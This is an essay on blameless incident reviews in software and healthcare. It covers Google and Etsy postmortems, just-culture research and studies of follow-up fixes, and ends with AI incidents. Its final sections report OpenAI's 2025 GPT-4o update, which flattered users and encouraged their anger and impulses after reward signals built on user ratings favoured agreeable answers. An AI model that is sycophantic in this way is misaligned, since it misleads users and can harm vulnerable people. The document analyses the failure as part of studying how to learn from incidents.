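The answers often lead to more than one cause. Perhaps the memory leak in the payments software made servers reply more slowly, while Tomas's change made other servers stop waiting for slow replies. The combination then caused most of the machines to fail, and the two that never received his change ran out of memory. In that case Ines and Tomas were each right about only part of the outage.

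Etsy and Google disagree about what the meeting is for. Google wants the writers to identify root causes and calls a postmortem without action items ineffective. It worries that people will forget vague promises to improve. At Etsy, Allspaw and colleagues tell facilitators not to look for causes or merge everyone's account into a single story. They think a good review can end without any fixes, since its purpose is to learn how people normally work. They worry that people who want to "do something" after a painful outage will add another graph to a crowded screen and make real warnings harder to spot.

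Both problems seem real, and the two companies' procedures differ less than their stated aims. Etsy's reviewers do usually produce fixes, but a small group meets again about two working days later to choose among them. At Google, each action needs an owner, a priority, a tracking number and an end state that somebody can check. Google engineers writing separately about action items say that every postmortem needs at least one action to limit future incidents and one to prevent them.

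Senior engineers at Google then check whether the draft is complete, and its writers share it as widely as they can, sometimes with customers. The company has kept thousands of postmortems since 2009. Employees discuss them in reading clubs, and new engineers act out old incidents as training. At a company-wide meeting in 2014, one engineer described how his release had brought down a critical service for four minutes. His colleagues had given him two small bonuses for quickly undoing the release, and thousands of people, including the founders, applauded. This presumably persuaded some of the audience that they could safely admit a mistake, at least one they had fixed within minutes.

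### Two accounts of one Google outage

In its workbook, Google compares the postmortem that its engineers wrote after a real outage with a bad postmortem of the same incident. The incident began when Google retired a rack of servers, which involved erasing their disks. The automation listed the active machines in the rack and passed the list to a second program, which was meant to erase only those machines. The erasing worked but a later step failed, so the engineers ran the process again.

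This time the list was empty, because the process had already removed the machines. The second program treated an empty list as "no filter" instead of "no machines", and within minutes it erased the disks of every machine of that type in the world. Google's main data centres handled the traffic, so few users noticed, but reinstalling the machines took two days.

The second attempt is an example of local rationality. A process had failed halfway through, and most engineers would try running it again. Anyone who says they should have checked the list first is relying on knowledge of a bug that nobody had found yet.

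The next table sets some of the faults that Google points out in the bad postmortem against the corresponding parts of the real one.

| Bad postmortem | Real postmortem | What the reader gains |
|---|---|---|
| Holds one engineer solely responsible and refers to "careless ignorance" | Explains what went wrong instead of who did it | The flaws in the automation that made a second attempt so destructive |
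| Blames the whole team and singles out two members | Looks for flaws in systems run by several teams | Weaknesses outside the team that ran the process |
| Proposes to "make humans less error-prone" | Proposes an alert when too many machines go out of service | A change that somebody can build and check |
| Calls something "ridiculous" and marvels that Google survived | Gives traffic levels and other measurements, with links to the data | The size of the outage |

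The bad postmortem also has an action item aimed at an engineer for giving in to pressure and mismanaging a handover between two sites. Somebody was pressuring her, and the handover was apparently easy to get wrong. Both are useful leads, but an action item about her conduct doesn't follow up on either.

Google chose the bad example to show as many faults as possible, so we can't tell from the comparison how much harm the blame did by itself. The bad version also lacked background information, had four owners and came out four months late, while the engineers circulated the real one within a week. Google credits the fixes from the original postmortem with greatly limiting the damage from a similar incident three years later. That suggests the fixes were good, but engineers could have made the same ones after a less polite review.

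Removing angry language from a complaint can also remove facts. Google's first handbook gives two versions of one such complaint. In the first, an exasperated engineer demands a complete rewrite of a system that has broken down every week for nine months. The "blameless" version politely proposes the rewrite and adds that the manual is long and hard to learn, but it leaves out the weekly breakdowns, which are the best reason for the rewrite. The first version doesn't blame a person either, so a better edit would have kept the nine months of breakdowns and dropped the threat to rewrite the system alone.

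Google's rule covers teams as well as individuals, so writing "platform was careless" instead of "Tomas was careless" still breaks it. The Friday Deploy's *Is your "blameless" culture really blameless?* opens with the sort of meeting the rule should prevent, in which one person complains that the infrastructure team should have noticed the warnings and another replies that the developer obviously hadn't run a test. Google also asks everyone involved in an incident to help write the postmortem, because a team working alone can easily miss contributing causes. If the platform team wrote up the shop's outage by itself, it would probably concentrate on the memory leak and could miss other causes.

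### Whether anyone answers for the failure

When an engineer causes an outage and then carries on as before, managers may conclude that nobody is held accountable. In O'Reilly's *Dave Zwieback on learning reviews and humans keeping pace with complex systems*, Zwieback replies that punishment defeats accountability, because a company that punishes people won't get a full account of what happened from them. This is a good answer when someone made an honest mistake, but it doesn't help much with someone who wasn't trying.

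Wachter describes such a case, with the names changed. Scott Torrence, aged 36, hit his head playing basketball and went to a rural hospital that had no brain scanner. The emergency doctor twice asked a neurologist at the regional hospital to accept him, and the neurologist twice refused. Another doctor there finally accepted Torrence, who got worse overnight. When reached at home, the neurologist said he would see Torrence in the morning, but by then he had died of a stroke from a torn artery.

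A blameless review would turn up useful facts even here. The neurologist had heard that the brain scan was normal, but that type of scan shows the damaged part of the brain poorly. The rural doctor had no way to appeal the neurologist's refusals. Still, Wachter thinks refusing to come in and see a patient who was rapidly getting worse looks like a personal failing, and it's hard to disagree.

Reason wrote that a "no-blame" culture is "neither feasible nor desirable", because workers would have no faith in a system that let everyone off. In his substitution test, reviewers consider whether other people with similar training and experience would probably have made the same mistake in the same circumstances. If so, punishing this person makes little sense. The Google engineers who ran the process again would easily pass this test. Wachter cites a version by the safety experts Allan Frankel and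 Michael Leonard in which reviewers also consider whether the person was knowingly impaired, consciously chose to do something unsafe, or has a history of unsafe acts.

Marx, an engineer and lawyer, popularised a division of conduct into three kinds:

- Human error is something a person didn't mean to do, such as typing the wrong number.
- At-risk behaviour is a shortcut that the person doesn't think is risky, such as rolling through a stop sign at a quiet junction.
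- Reckless behaviour is consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

Only recklessness deserves blame under this scheme. In his 2001 primer, which uses slightly different labels, Marx works through several cases from the handling of blood for transfusion. In one, a woman new to the job took a blood sample from a patient who was annoyed by the bright lights. To let the patient rest, she turned off the lights and labelled the tubes at the nurses' station instead of the bedside, which broke a rule. She also labelled a tube that a nurse had put down there without a label. As a result, the patient received the wrong blood and had a moderately severe reaction.

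In another case, a technologist needed a second person to check a unit of blood, but the only one available was a supervisor she disliked and avoided speaking to. She forged an absent colleague's initials and sent out the blood. It was the correct unit and harmed nobody.

Marx considers the forger reckless but not the woman who mislabelled the tube, although only the mislabelling hurt a patient. A hospital that based punishment on harm would punish the wrong woman. Marx also asks what the woman at the nurses' station would have said if breaking a rule automatically led to discipline. She might have claimed that she followed the procedure and didn't know how the mix-up happened, and the hospital would not have learned what went wrong.

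Wachter and Pronovost (2009) argued in *Balancing "no blame" with accountability in patient safety* that hospitals had become too reluctant to punish. Their main example was hand washing. Wachter says in *Physician accountability for violation of safety rules* (The Health Care Blog, 2009) that staff at most hospitals clean their hands only 30 to 70 per cent of the times they should, even with gel dispensers every couple of feet. He adds that his own hospital would suspend him for not signing his discharge notes but would do nothing if he didn't clean his hands for five years.

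Wachter and Pronovost call "no blame" a tool and "not a moral imperative". They would consider penalties, from a stern rebuke to suspension, only if all these conditions held:

- The safety problem is important.
- Strong evidence shows that the practice reduces harm.
- The hospital has taught staff about the practice and the evidence.
- The hospital has made the practice easy to follow and dealt with any unexpected side effects.
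- Doctors know what the hospital will hold them accountable for.
- The hospital checks compliance fairly and openly.

These conditions don't apply to most incident reviews, because they concern people who keep ignoring a well-known rule. An inspector can also see whether a doctor cleans her hands, so the hospital doesn't need her to confess, but only Tomas can explain what he was thinking at 14:02. An organisation could therefore penalise some conduct that it can observe itself while protecting what people tell it in a review.

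### Who decides what counts as reckless

All these tests require judgement. Dekker objects to guidance which suggests that an organisation can draw a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct in advance and then simply apply it. Even deciding whether someone knowingly broke a procedure takes judgement, because people often have to adapt written procedures to get the work done. Definitions of negligence depend on what is "reasonable" or "normal", and people will disagree about that. Under the European directive, a state promises not to prosecute anyone who reports an incident unless there was gross negligence, but the state's own courts decide what gross negligence is.

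Dekker gives the example of a British heart surgeon who moved to New Zealand, where he faced manslaughter charges after three patients died. The deaths might have been crimes, but they might also have shown that the country didn't check foreign surgeons' skills well enough, or that the hospital had given him medical students as assistants when he needed junior doctors. Several of these explanations could be true together, and each suggests a different remedy. Dekker argues that treating the deaths as a crime can stop people from considering the other remedies.

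He accepts that people have to make such judgements, and his argument is strongest for cases in the middle. Few people would defend the forged initials, however they described them. But a hospital that only punished the technologist could miss that one of its safety checks depended on two people who weren't speaking to each other.

Who decides whether behaviour was reckless has practical consequences. Wachter reports that some American hospitals disciplined nurses for reckless behaviour but not doctors. Most doctors were self-employed and could take their patients, and the revenue from them, to another hospital. A clearer definition of recklessness wouldn't have fixed this unequal treatment. In the shop, the payments team would have reason to doubt a ruling by Tomas's manager that his change was an honest mistake, and Tomas would probably say less if Ines's manager were deciding.

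### Noticing blame instead of forbidding it

Some engineers think a review can't be truly blameless. In TechBeacon's *Blameless postmortems don't work. Here's what does*, J. Paul Reed compares these meetings to a tense holiday dinner where everyone keeps smiling until someone no longer can. He cites the researcher Brené Brown, who describes blame as "a way to discharge pain and discomfort", and argues that people evolved to do it. He recommends "blame-aware" reviews, in which the group expects people to blame each other or themselves, acknowledges it when it happens, and then returns to the incident.

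Reed's only evidence about evolution is a TED talk, but his advice depends just on people finding it hard to stop blaming, which seems safe to assume. Reed and Allspaw disagree less than their slogans suggest, because Allspaw had already accepted that people can't fully escape hindsight bias or the attribution error.

The more serious dispute is over whether to name the people involved. PagerDuty recommends asking what any responder might have done, because anyone could have made the same mistake. Taken too far, this advice stops people from discussing the mistake at all. The Friday Deploy describes meetings where people shut down any talk of "what Chuck did". Senior Oops Engineer argues that a group has to know who acted so that it can ask that person what he saw and believed. A company could address both concerns by using the person's name in the meeting and leaving it out of the version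 of the postmortem it sends to everyone else.

*Senior Oops Engineer* also defends blame as a way for groups to enforce their standards. People who blame someone owe the others a good reason, and anyone may ask for it. If Ines said that the platform team never tests anything, Tomas could ask which changes she meant, and her answer would give them a claim they could both check.

Whether these practices work depends partly on what happens outside the review. Reed advised a company whose postmortems stayed hostile despite its managers' efforts to improve them. A senior vice-president held a weekly meeting at which managers had to explain outages and "take responsibility". The managers who could blame each other the most did best there, so their teams used the postmortems to gather material for that meeting. A better facilitator in the teams' own meetings wouldn't have solved this, because the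 vice-president would still have rewarded blame.

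## Evidence that reviews without blame improve reporting and learning

The companies that recommend blameless reviews mostly do so because the reviews seem to have worked for them. Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues point out in *Learning From Software Failures* (2025) that these companies publish their policies but rarely report what their engineers experienced or whether the lessons lasted. A company that tried blameless reviews and gave them up has little reason to write a handbook about them, so the published accounts would probably be favourable even if most attempts had failed.

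The argument for the practice has three links. People who are less afraid report more of what goes wrong, more reporting leads to better analysis, and better analysis leads to fewer or milder failures. Each link needs its own evidence, because a hospital could easily collect twice as many reports and do nothing with them. The available studies also differ in how much they can show:

| Type of evidence | What it can show | Why it might mislead |
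|---|---|---|
| Practitioners' accounts | That people can run reviews this way and like them | Failed attempts go unpublished |
| Interviews and one-off surveys | That less fearful workplaces report more | Good management could cause both |
| Comparisons before and after a new policy | That reporting or reviews changed when the policy did | Something else may have changed too |
| Randomised trials | That removing blame caused the change | A simulation may lack the real fear of losing a job |

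### Better-led hospital units with more recorded errors

In a study published in 1996, Amy Edmondson found more recorded drug errors in hospital units whose members rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly. She had expected units with better leadership to make fewer errors. According to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a detailed summary of the study, medical investigators spent six months looking for errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals. They read charts, visited the units every day and collected confidential reports. The rate they recorded ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per thousand patient days. Edmondson separately surveyed the staff, and 159 of 289 replied. The correlation between the coaching ratings and the recorded errors was .74.

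Staff under good managers probably let the investigators see more of their mistakes, rather than making more. Coaching had a correlation of .79 with errors that came to light only through voluntary reports, but .31 with errors that the investigators also found in the charts, which staff could less easily keep quiet about. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results, ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, except for one unit. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said that her manager made her feel "on trial".

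With only eight units, though, chance could easily produce a gap as large as the one between .79 and .31. Staff's answers about their willingness to report also had weaker correlations with the error rate (.55 and .44), and neither correlation was statistically significant.

The study is still a good reason to distrust simple counts of recorded errors, which depend on both how many errors people make and what share of them they record. Suppose a unit makes 100 errors a month and records 20 of them. A new manager then makes people less afraid, so they make 80 errors and record half. Actual errors have fallen by a fifth, but recorded errors have doubled from 20 to 40. Recorded errors would have risen by the same amount if the unit had made twice as many errors and kept recording a fifth of them.

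Researchers have interpreted counts of reported errors in opposite ways. AHRQ PSNet's *The impact of safety organizing, trusted leadership, and care pathways* (2011) summarises a study in which Vogus and Sutcliffe treated reported medication errors as something for hospitals to reduce, while acknowledging the limits of error reports as data. Supporters of blameless review often treat more reports as a success. If a fall and a rise can both count as success, the number of reports can't be used to test whether the practice works. A rise in near-miss reports without a rise in serious injuries would be better evidence, because staff can keep quiet about a near miss much more easily than about a death.

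### Fear, immunity and official policy

Nurses often cite fear as a reason for not reporting incidents. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, a review of earlier research, lists fears of discipline, demotion, financial penalties and legal action. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From*, a review of the English National Health Service (NHS), describes mental health care focus groups in which many participants thought incident reports were mainly meant to assign blame. These accounts show that the fear is widespread. They can't show how many more reports a hospital would receive without it, because a lack of time may also keep the same nurses from reporting.

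Aviation provides more direct evidence because the authorities can change the consequences of reporting for the person who reports. In the case Dekker describes, reports fell by half when prosecutors charged air traffic controllers over a near miss. In the United States, pilots can send confidential reports to a system that NASA runs. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, although the waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The waiver also gives a pilot who suspects that a controller noticed his mistake a selfish reason to report it, so the number of reports doesn't show how pilots would behave if reporting were safe but brought no benefit.

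An organisation can also announce a blameless policy without making its staff feel safer. *How effectively has a Just Culture been adopted* describes successive NHS attempts to establish a "no-blame culture", a "fair blame culture" and an "open and fair culture". Official reviews still found that clinicians expected blame, and 25.1 per cent of respondents to an NHS staff survey felt insecure about raising a concern about unsafe practice.

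People's beliefs about their workplace may improve even when their experience of it doesn't. In *Learning in radiation oncology*, staff at a cancer treatment department answered a survey before and after it introduced a new reporting system. The share who thought the department had a no-blame culture rose from 83 to 92 per cent, but the share who had seen or personally received negative treatment because of a report also rose, from 20 to 23 per cent. Only about 70 people answered each time, so the second rise amounts to roughly one person. The question also covered events from any time, so an old reprimand would still count after the department had changed.

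### Mersey Care

The best-known attempt to change a whole organisation took place at Mersey Care, an NHS mental health and community care trust in Liverpool. In 2016 the trust introduced a "restorative just culture". After an incident, managers were supposed to find out who had been hurt, what they needed and who should provide it, instead of deciding how severely to punish someone. The trust also rewrote its policies in less judgemental language and appointed volunteers across its sites to promote the new approach.

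Kaur, de Boer and colleagues report in *Restorative Just Culture* that disciplinary and suspension cases in two operational units fell from 66 to 37. Reports of adverse events rose by 7 to 18 per cent a year from 2014 to 2017. Requests for face-to-face counselling rose from an average of 283 a year to 378.

The fall in suspensions is weak evidence that the culture changed, because the trust had frozen suspensions except where there was evidence of a threat. The reporting figures are more relevant, but reports began to rise in 2014, about two years before the programme. Kaur and colleagues also assume that the true number of incidents stayed about the same, so that extra reports must mean greater openness, but Edmondson's study made that assumption hard to take for granted.

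Their estimate that the programme saved £2.5 million has a similar weakness. They added up the savings that coincided with the programme and credited it with half, without any way to measure its share. They interviewed managers and staff representatives rather than the front-line workers who would decide whether to file a report. Two of the five authors worked for the trust.

Later comparisons are even harder to interpret. Northumbria University's *Transformative learning programme to improve workplace wellbeing and cut business costs* (2020), which announces courses run jointly with the trust, credits the approach with fewer dismissals and suspensions. By then the trust had greatly expanded. NHS North West Leadership Academy's *Sustaining cultural improvement through change* reports that it grew from 3,000 staff in 2016 to 11,000 in 2021, largely through acquisitions, so many of the people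 in the later figures had come from organisations with different habits and kinds of work.

Kyriakeli, Tsara and colleagues (2026), in *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents*, reviewed 44 studies published since 2021. None followed incident reporting over time to see whether it changed with the organisation's response. Forty measured the distress or recovery of the staff involved in an incident, and staff generally suffered less where the response was supportive and non-punitive. Most of the studies were surveys that can't establish cause and effect, but reducing distress would be a good reason to treat people more kindly even if reporting stayed the same.

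### Whether reviews get better

The Gold Coast mental health service in Queensland, Australia, adopted a similar approach in late 2018. Its reviews began to include the team that had treated the patient, and families could contribute. *Restorative just culture significantly improves stakeholder inclusion, second victim experiences* (Turner, Sveticic and colleagues, 2022) compared reviews of 39 incidents in the two years before the change with reviews of 19 in the year after.

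| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations per incident | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| Recommendations with a plan to check that someone had carried them out | 64.8% | 96.0% |
| Recommendations with a plan to evaluate whether they solved the problem | 7.0% | 22.7% |
| Recommendations that auditors rated "weak" | 73.2% | 61.3% |

A weak recommendation depends on individuals behaving differently, for example by following a new rule or heeding a warning. Most recommendations were still weak under the new approach, even though it was supposed to look beyond individuals. But recommendations that the auditors rated moderate or strong increased from about one for every two incidents to about three for every two.

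Over roughly the same period, from 2017 to 2019, the share of staff who feared disciplinary action after an incident fell from 34.9 to 27.3 per cent, and the share who trusted the hospital to handle incidents fairly rose from 25.3 to 40.3 per cent. About half of the workforce answered each survey. The fall in fear and the improvement in reviews are what the theory predicts, but these figures don't show whether staff also reported more incidents, which is supposed to link the two.

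But other changes could explain much of the improvement. All 39 earlier incidents had caused death or permanent harm, compared with 9 of the 19 later ones. Reviewers may well get more useful information when the patient survived and can describe what happened. The service had also given staff a guide to writing specific, measurable and strong recommendations, and the auditors scored recommendations on nearly the same criteria. The guide might have raised the scores even if managers had gone on blaming people. Dekker, whose ideas shaped the programmes in Queensland and Liverpool, co-wrote both evaluations.

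The evidence from software describes what reviews produce but doesn't compare different kinds of review. In the preliminary study *Learning From Lessons Learned* (2024), Sillito and Pope read 13 incident reports from companies such as GitHub, Cloudflare and Slack, and interviewed seven practitioners. The reports contained 50 lessons, of which 14 concerned the companies' core systems and 12 concerned how people had responded to the incident. In one case, several engineers had looked at the configuration changes that set off the failure and dismissed them as irrelevant. A review that stopped after identifying who made the changes could have missed this second mistake.

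Only 29 of the 50 lessons came with a planned action. Engineers may still remember the others when they make later decisions, and Allspaw and colleagues think a good review can end without fixes. But Sillito and Pope describe a team at a large technology company that had recorded the lesson "configuration is code" after an outage affecting millions of users. The engineers debated over lunch what the lesson meant for the company. They had fixed the specific faults, but configuration changes kept causing incidents.

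Anandayuvaraj and colleagues expected a national space research centre to be better at learning from software failures, since its own can be so costly. They interviewed ten engineers there and several at other organisations where reliability is critical. All ten engineers at the centre had seen the same kinds of failure recur. Lessons mostly stayed in people's heads, and the team relied heavily on one senior engineer who remembered old problems. He recalled a distressed project manager phoning because a satellite wouldn't start. The cause was a fault he knew somebody had fixed three months earlier.

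The engineers mainly attributed the lack of learning to a shortage of time, staff turnover and notes scattered across several systems. If they were right, removing blame would have helped them little. They might have been reluctant to mention blame, though, because the interviewer was an intern whose two advisers worked at the centre and had suggested whom to interview. An engineer at another organisation said that several investigations there had found the same root cause, but the company never made fixing it a priority.

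### What happened to 1,362 proposed fixes

Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, publishes its incident reports and most of the engineering work that follows them. Pope and Sillito (2026) used these records to track 1,362 action items from 477 reports written between 2015 and 2024. About 30 per cent of the action items didn't link to a task or code change that could show whether anyone carried them out.

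The action items linked to 810 public tasks. By the spring of 2025, engineers had completed 72.6 per cent of these and abandoned 10.9 per cent, and the rest were still open. They had completed 61.6 per cent of a comparison sample of Wikimedia tasks that didn't come from incidents. Most of the difference arose because more of the comparison tasks turned out to be duplicates or invalid. The completion rate suggests that engineers don't usually forget these tasks after the meeting, but it leaves out action items without links, which may be the ones that people forgot.

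Closed tasks from incidents had been open for a median of 68 days, compared with 29 days for other closed tasks, and a quarter of them had taken longer than 447 days. Engineers gave incident tasks higher priority on average, but higher-priority tasks generally weren't finished faster. The exception was the small group marked "Unbreak Now!", which took a median of 12 hours.

Pope and Sillito read a sample of the slow tasks to find out why they took so long. Some required a long investigation because the engineers still didn't understand what had happened. Others competed with planned work or got lost because nobody clearly owned them. Google's rule that every action needs an owner could keep tasks from getting lost, but it wouldn't shorten a difficult investigation, and a quick fix based on a wrong explanation could be worse than a slow fix.

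Just over half of the code changes were to the repository that controls Wikimedia's server configuration, compared with 12 per cent of changes in the other sample. Many of them adjusted monitoring, alerts or logs. Most would probably count as moderate by the Gold Coast auditors' standard, because they change the system but still rely on somebody noticing an alert. The comparison somewhat favours software, since Pope and Sillito looked at code and would not have counted a reminder to be careful.

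The researchers followed each change only until it entered the code repository, so they can't say whether it prevented a failure. They also didn't compare blameless reviews with any other kind. The number of incident reports in their data fell from 124 in 2015 and 2016 to 55 in 2023 and 2024. Wikimedia may have become more reliable, or its engineers may have written up fewer of its failures.

### Whether failures become rarer

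Kyriakeli and colleagues describe a programme that seemed to reduce harm in an intensive care unit. The unit gave nurses mindfulness training and support after incidents, made its management less punitive and changed its procedures for reporting adverse events. Recorded adverse events fell from 50 to 33. Because these changes happened together, nobody can tell which mattered, and the new reporting procedures could have affected the count directly. The researchers also compared groups of nurses from different years.

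Some papers cite lower death rates in hospitals with more open cultures. *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients*, for example, links restorative just culture with better recommendations and lower mortality. Deaths are a better outcome to measure than drug errors because they are much harder to hide. But a well-run hospital may have enough nurses and good equipment as well as managers who are patient with staff, so the association doesn't show that less blame prevented deaths. Kyriakeli and colleagues conclude that the research they reviewed doesn't establish a reduction in patient harm.

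The usual evidence for software companies comes from surveys. DORA, a research programme now at Google, has surveyed software professionals for years and reported that teams with trusting cultures, where people share information freely, tend to deliver software faster and more reliably. The same people usually describe both their culture and their results, so a respondent with a positive outlook may overrate both. Good results could also lead to a trusting culture, since a team whose releases rarely fail has few occasions to blame anyone. *Psychological Safety in Software Engineering Teams* (2026), a review of research on whether team members feel able to speak up, likewise reports associations with supportive cultures and calls for studies that follow teams over time.

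Software companies are better placed than hospitals to do such studies. If a checkout page stops working for forty minutes, the monitoring system usually records it whether or not anyone admits causing it. A company can therefore count many of its outages without relying on people to report them, which Edmondson thought impossible in most real workplaces. It would still need people to reveal near misses and explain why the outages happened.

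### A trial of blamelessness itself

Nobody appears to have published a trial comparing blameless reviews with reviews that assign blame. Among the recent hospital programmes that Kyriakeli and colleagues examined, only the evaluation of the mindfulness programme had a comparison group.

Researchers have good evidence that reviewing a performance helps people learn. *Effect of Computer Debriefing on Acquisition and Retention of Learning* describes a randomised trial in which people practised reviving a newborn baby in a computer simulation. Those who also received a computer debriefing did better on knowledge and on skills such as teamwork and decision-making. The paper cites a review of 108 studies comparing debriefing with no debriefing, which found benefits for every kind of knowledge and skill measured. A company that replaces a brief reprimand with an hour of careful discussion may therefore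 learn more because of the discussion, but attribute the improvement to the lack of blame.

To separate the two effects, researchers could put teams of engineers through the same simulated outage, with several causes planted in advance. They would randomly assign the teams to one of three conditions:

1. The team moves on to other work without a review.
2. The team spends an hour establishing what happened and who was at fault.
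3. The team spends an hour on a blameless review, with the same timeline and an equally skilled facilitator.

Comparing the first two conditions would show what a review achieves even when it assigns blame, and comparing the last two would show the effect of removing blame. Since the researchers planted the causes, they could count how many each team found, then test the teams on a second outage with some of the same hazards. The engineers would need something real to lose, such as part of their pay, because a verdict without consequences may not make anyone afraid to speak.

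A simulation still couldn't show whether real failures become rarer over a year. To test that, a company that assigns blame could switch a random half of its departments to blameless reviews. All the departments would keep the same rules for when to hold a review, how long to spend on it and how to track the fixes. The company would have to randomise whole departments rather than individual teams, because engineers on neighbouring teams talk and often answer to the same vice-president. Monitoring systems would count the outages.

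The trial would have to be large. Suppose each team normally has four serious outages a year, and blameless reviews would prevent one of them. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this, the researchers would need to follow about 55 teams for a year in departments that kept assigning blame, and another 55 in departments that used blameless reviews. The first group would have about 220 outages. The trial would actually need more teams than this, because some teams run much more fragile systems than others.

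## Using blameless review on failures that divide groups

The director of the online shop can give both Ines and Tomas access to the logs, promise that neither will lose pay for describing a mistake, and order whatever fix they agree on. No one has that authority over two rival AI companies, or over a company and its critics. The table lists what a workplace postmortem relies on and what rival groups could still do without those things.

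| What a workplace review relies on | How it can fail between rivals | What they can still do |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed failure | One side denies that anything went wrong | Pick a narrower event that both accept |
| A shared goal | Each side gains if the other looks bad | Agree only on producing an accurate record |
| Access to records | One company holds the logs | Build a timeline from public sources and mark the gaps |
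| Protection for people who speak | Employees could lose their jobs or end up in court | Let a third party collect accounts in confidence |
| Authority to make changes | Nobody can give orders to both sides | Each side commits publicly to changes of its own |

A critic can apply parts of blameless review using only public documents, without cooperation from the people involved. The critic can start the timeline before the failure, consider how a decision looked to the people making it, and leave out guesses about their character. But the critic can't promise the people involved that they will keep their jobs, so they may withhold the most valuable evidence.

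The authority to fix failures is also hard to replace. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that many AI failures arise across models, tools, operators and institutions. No single organisation could fix such a failure.

Competitors can still learn from shared reviews, though, as airlines do from each other's crashes. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes how specialist teams investigate aviation accidents and put the results in public databases, so an airline doesn't have to trust a rival's version of events. AI has incident databases but no comparable investigators.

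### OpenAI's flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users complained almost immediately that it was sycophantic. It flattered them, confirmed their doubts, and encouraged their anger and impulses. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and gave few details. The programmer Simon Willison called that post "relatively thin". He much preferred the longer account OpenAI published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which reminded him of "a good outage postmortem" (Willison, 2025). The table compares this longer account with an invented one of the kind an angry critic might write.

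| | An account that blames a group | OpenAI's longer account |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the model flatter people? | The growth team wanted users hooked. | Several changes that looked good separately seem to have combined badly. |
| Why did testing miss it? | Nobody there cares about safety. | No test before launch measured sycophancy, and users in a small trial liked the new version. |
| Why did OpenAI release it? | The growth team overruled everyone with a conscience. | Some expert testers felt that something was off, but the company trusted the positive results. |
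| What should change? | Get rid of the growth team. | Test for sycophancy, and let concerns about behaviour stop a launch even when the measurements look good. |

OpenAI's version explains how people who wanted an honest chatbot could have built a flattering one. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably increased sycophancy further because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

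The longer account also shows why the decision was hard. The company had good test results and satisfied trial users, while a few testers had misgivings about the model's tone. Many sensible people would have launched on that evidence, although OpenAI concedes that launching "was the wrong call". The critic wants to replace the people who made the decision, but their replacements would have had the same data and lacked the same test.

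OpenAI left out important information, however. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them said that trial users were more likely to come back daily to the version OpenAI chose. The rate at which users returned had become an important measure for the team behind ChatGPT. OpenAI had written only that its trials look at "usage patterns", among other things.

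The two accounts also seem to conflict. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, but three employees said the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, apparently before the launch. The version OpenAI restored, from late March, was sycophantic too, but the company kept it because it didn't want to lose improvements in maths, science and coding. OpenAI described this version as having "more balanced responses", which may have been true compared with the version it withdrew.

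None of this shows that anyone wanted to harm users. But "we had no test" is an incomplete explanation. Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for a while. A good reviewer would therefore ask why OpenAI still had no such test in 2025 and how much the return rate influenced the decision. OpenAI published its account within a week of the rollback, which may explain some of the gaps. Some of the employees who later filled those gaps spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

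Outsiders can do part of this work without a company's help. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), for example, compares what companies said publicly about sycophancy with what they did.

People could also disagree about which failure to review. By OpenAI's account, the failure lasted about four days, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries followed the problem through the spring and summer and found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people were hospitalized and three died, although the cases don't show how much the chatbot contributed to each crisis. Some users thought the failure was getting rid of GPT-4o. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI was about to retire the model in early 2026, a small group begged the chief executive, Sam Altman, to keep it.

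*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the question of when an incident begins and ends as unresolved. Opponents could avoid that question by reviewing a single decision, such as OpenAI's choice to restore the March version. They can agree that OpenAI made that decision without agreeing that it was a failure.

### Anthropic's bugs and trade-offs

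Anthropic published a postmortem in September 2025 after users complained that its Claude models had got worse. The company traced the problem to three infrastructure bugs that had intermittently degraded answers in August and early September, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). During the investigation, it posted updates on its public status page, *Model output quality* (2025). It announced there that it had found the causes, and published the postmortem five days later.

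Anthropic's three bugs were closer to an ordinary software incident than the GPT-4o update was, since nobody had to defend a decision to release something users liked. Yet Anthropic also used the postmortem to deny that it had lowered quality on purpose. In a passage Willison quotes, the company wrote that it never makes its models worse because of heavy demand, the hour or the strain on its servers. Its detailed account of the bugs makes that denial more believable, but customers had no records to check it against.

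The same suspicion came back in the spring of 2026, when users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained for weeks about its work. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company described three changes:

- On 4 March it lowered the tool's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long thinking made the program appear frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
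- On 26 March it released a change that was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, after an hour without use. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, until engineers fixed the bug on 10 April.
- On 16 April it told the model to write no more than 25 words between actions. A broader set of tests then showed a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

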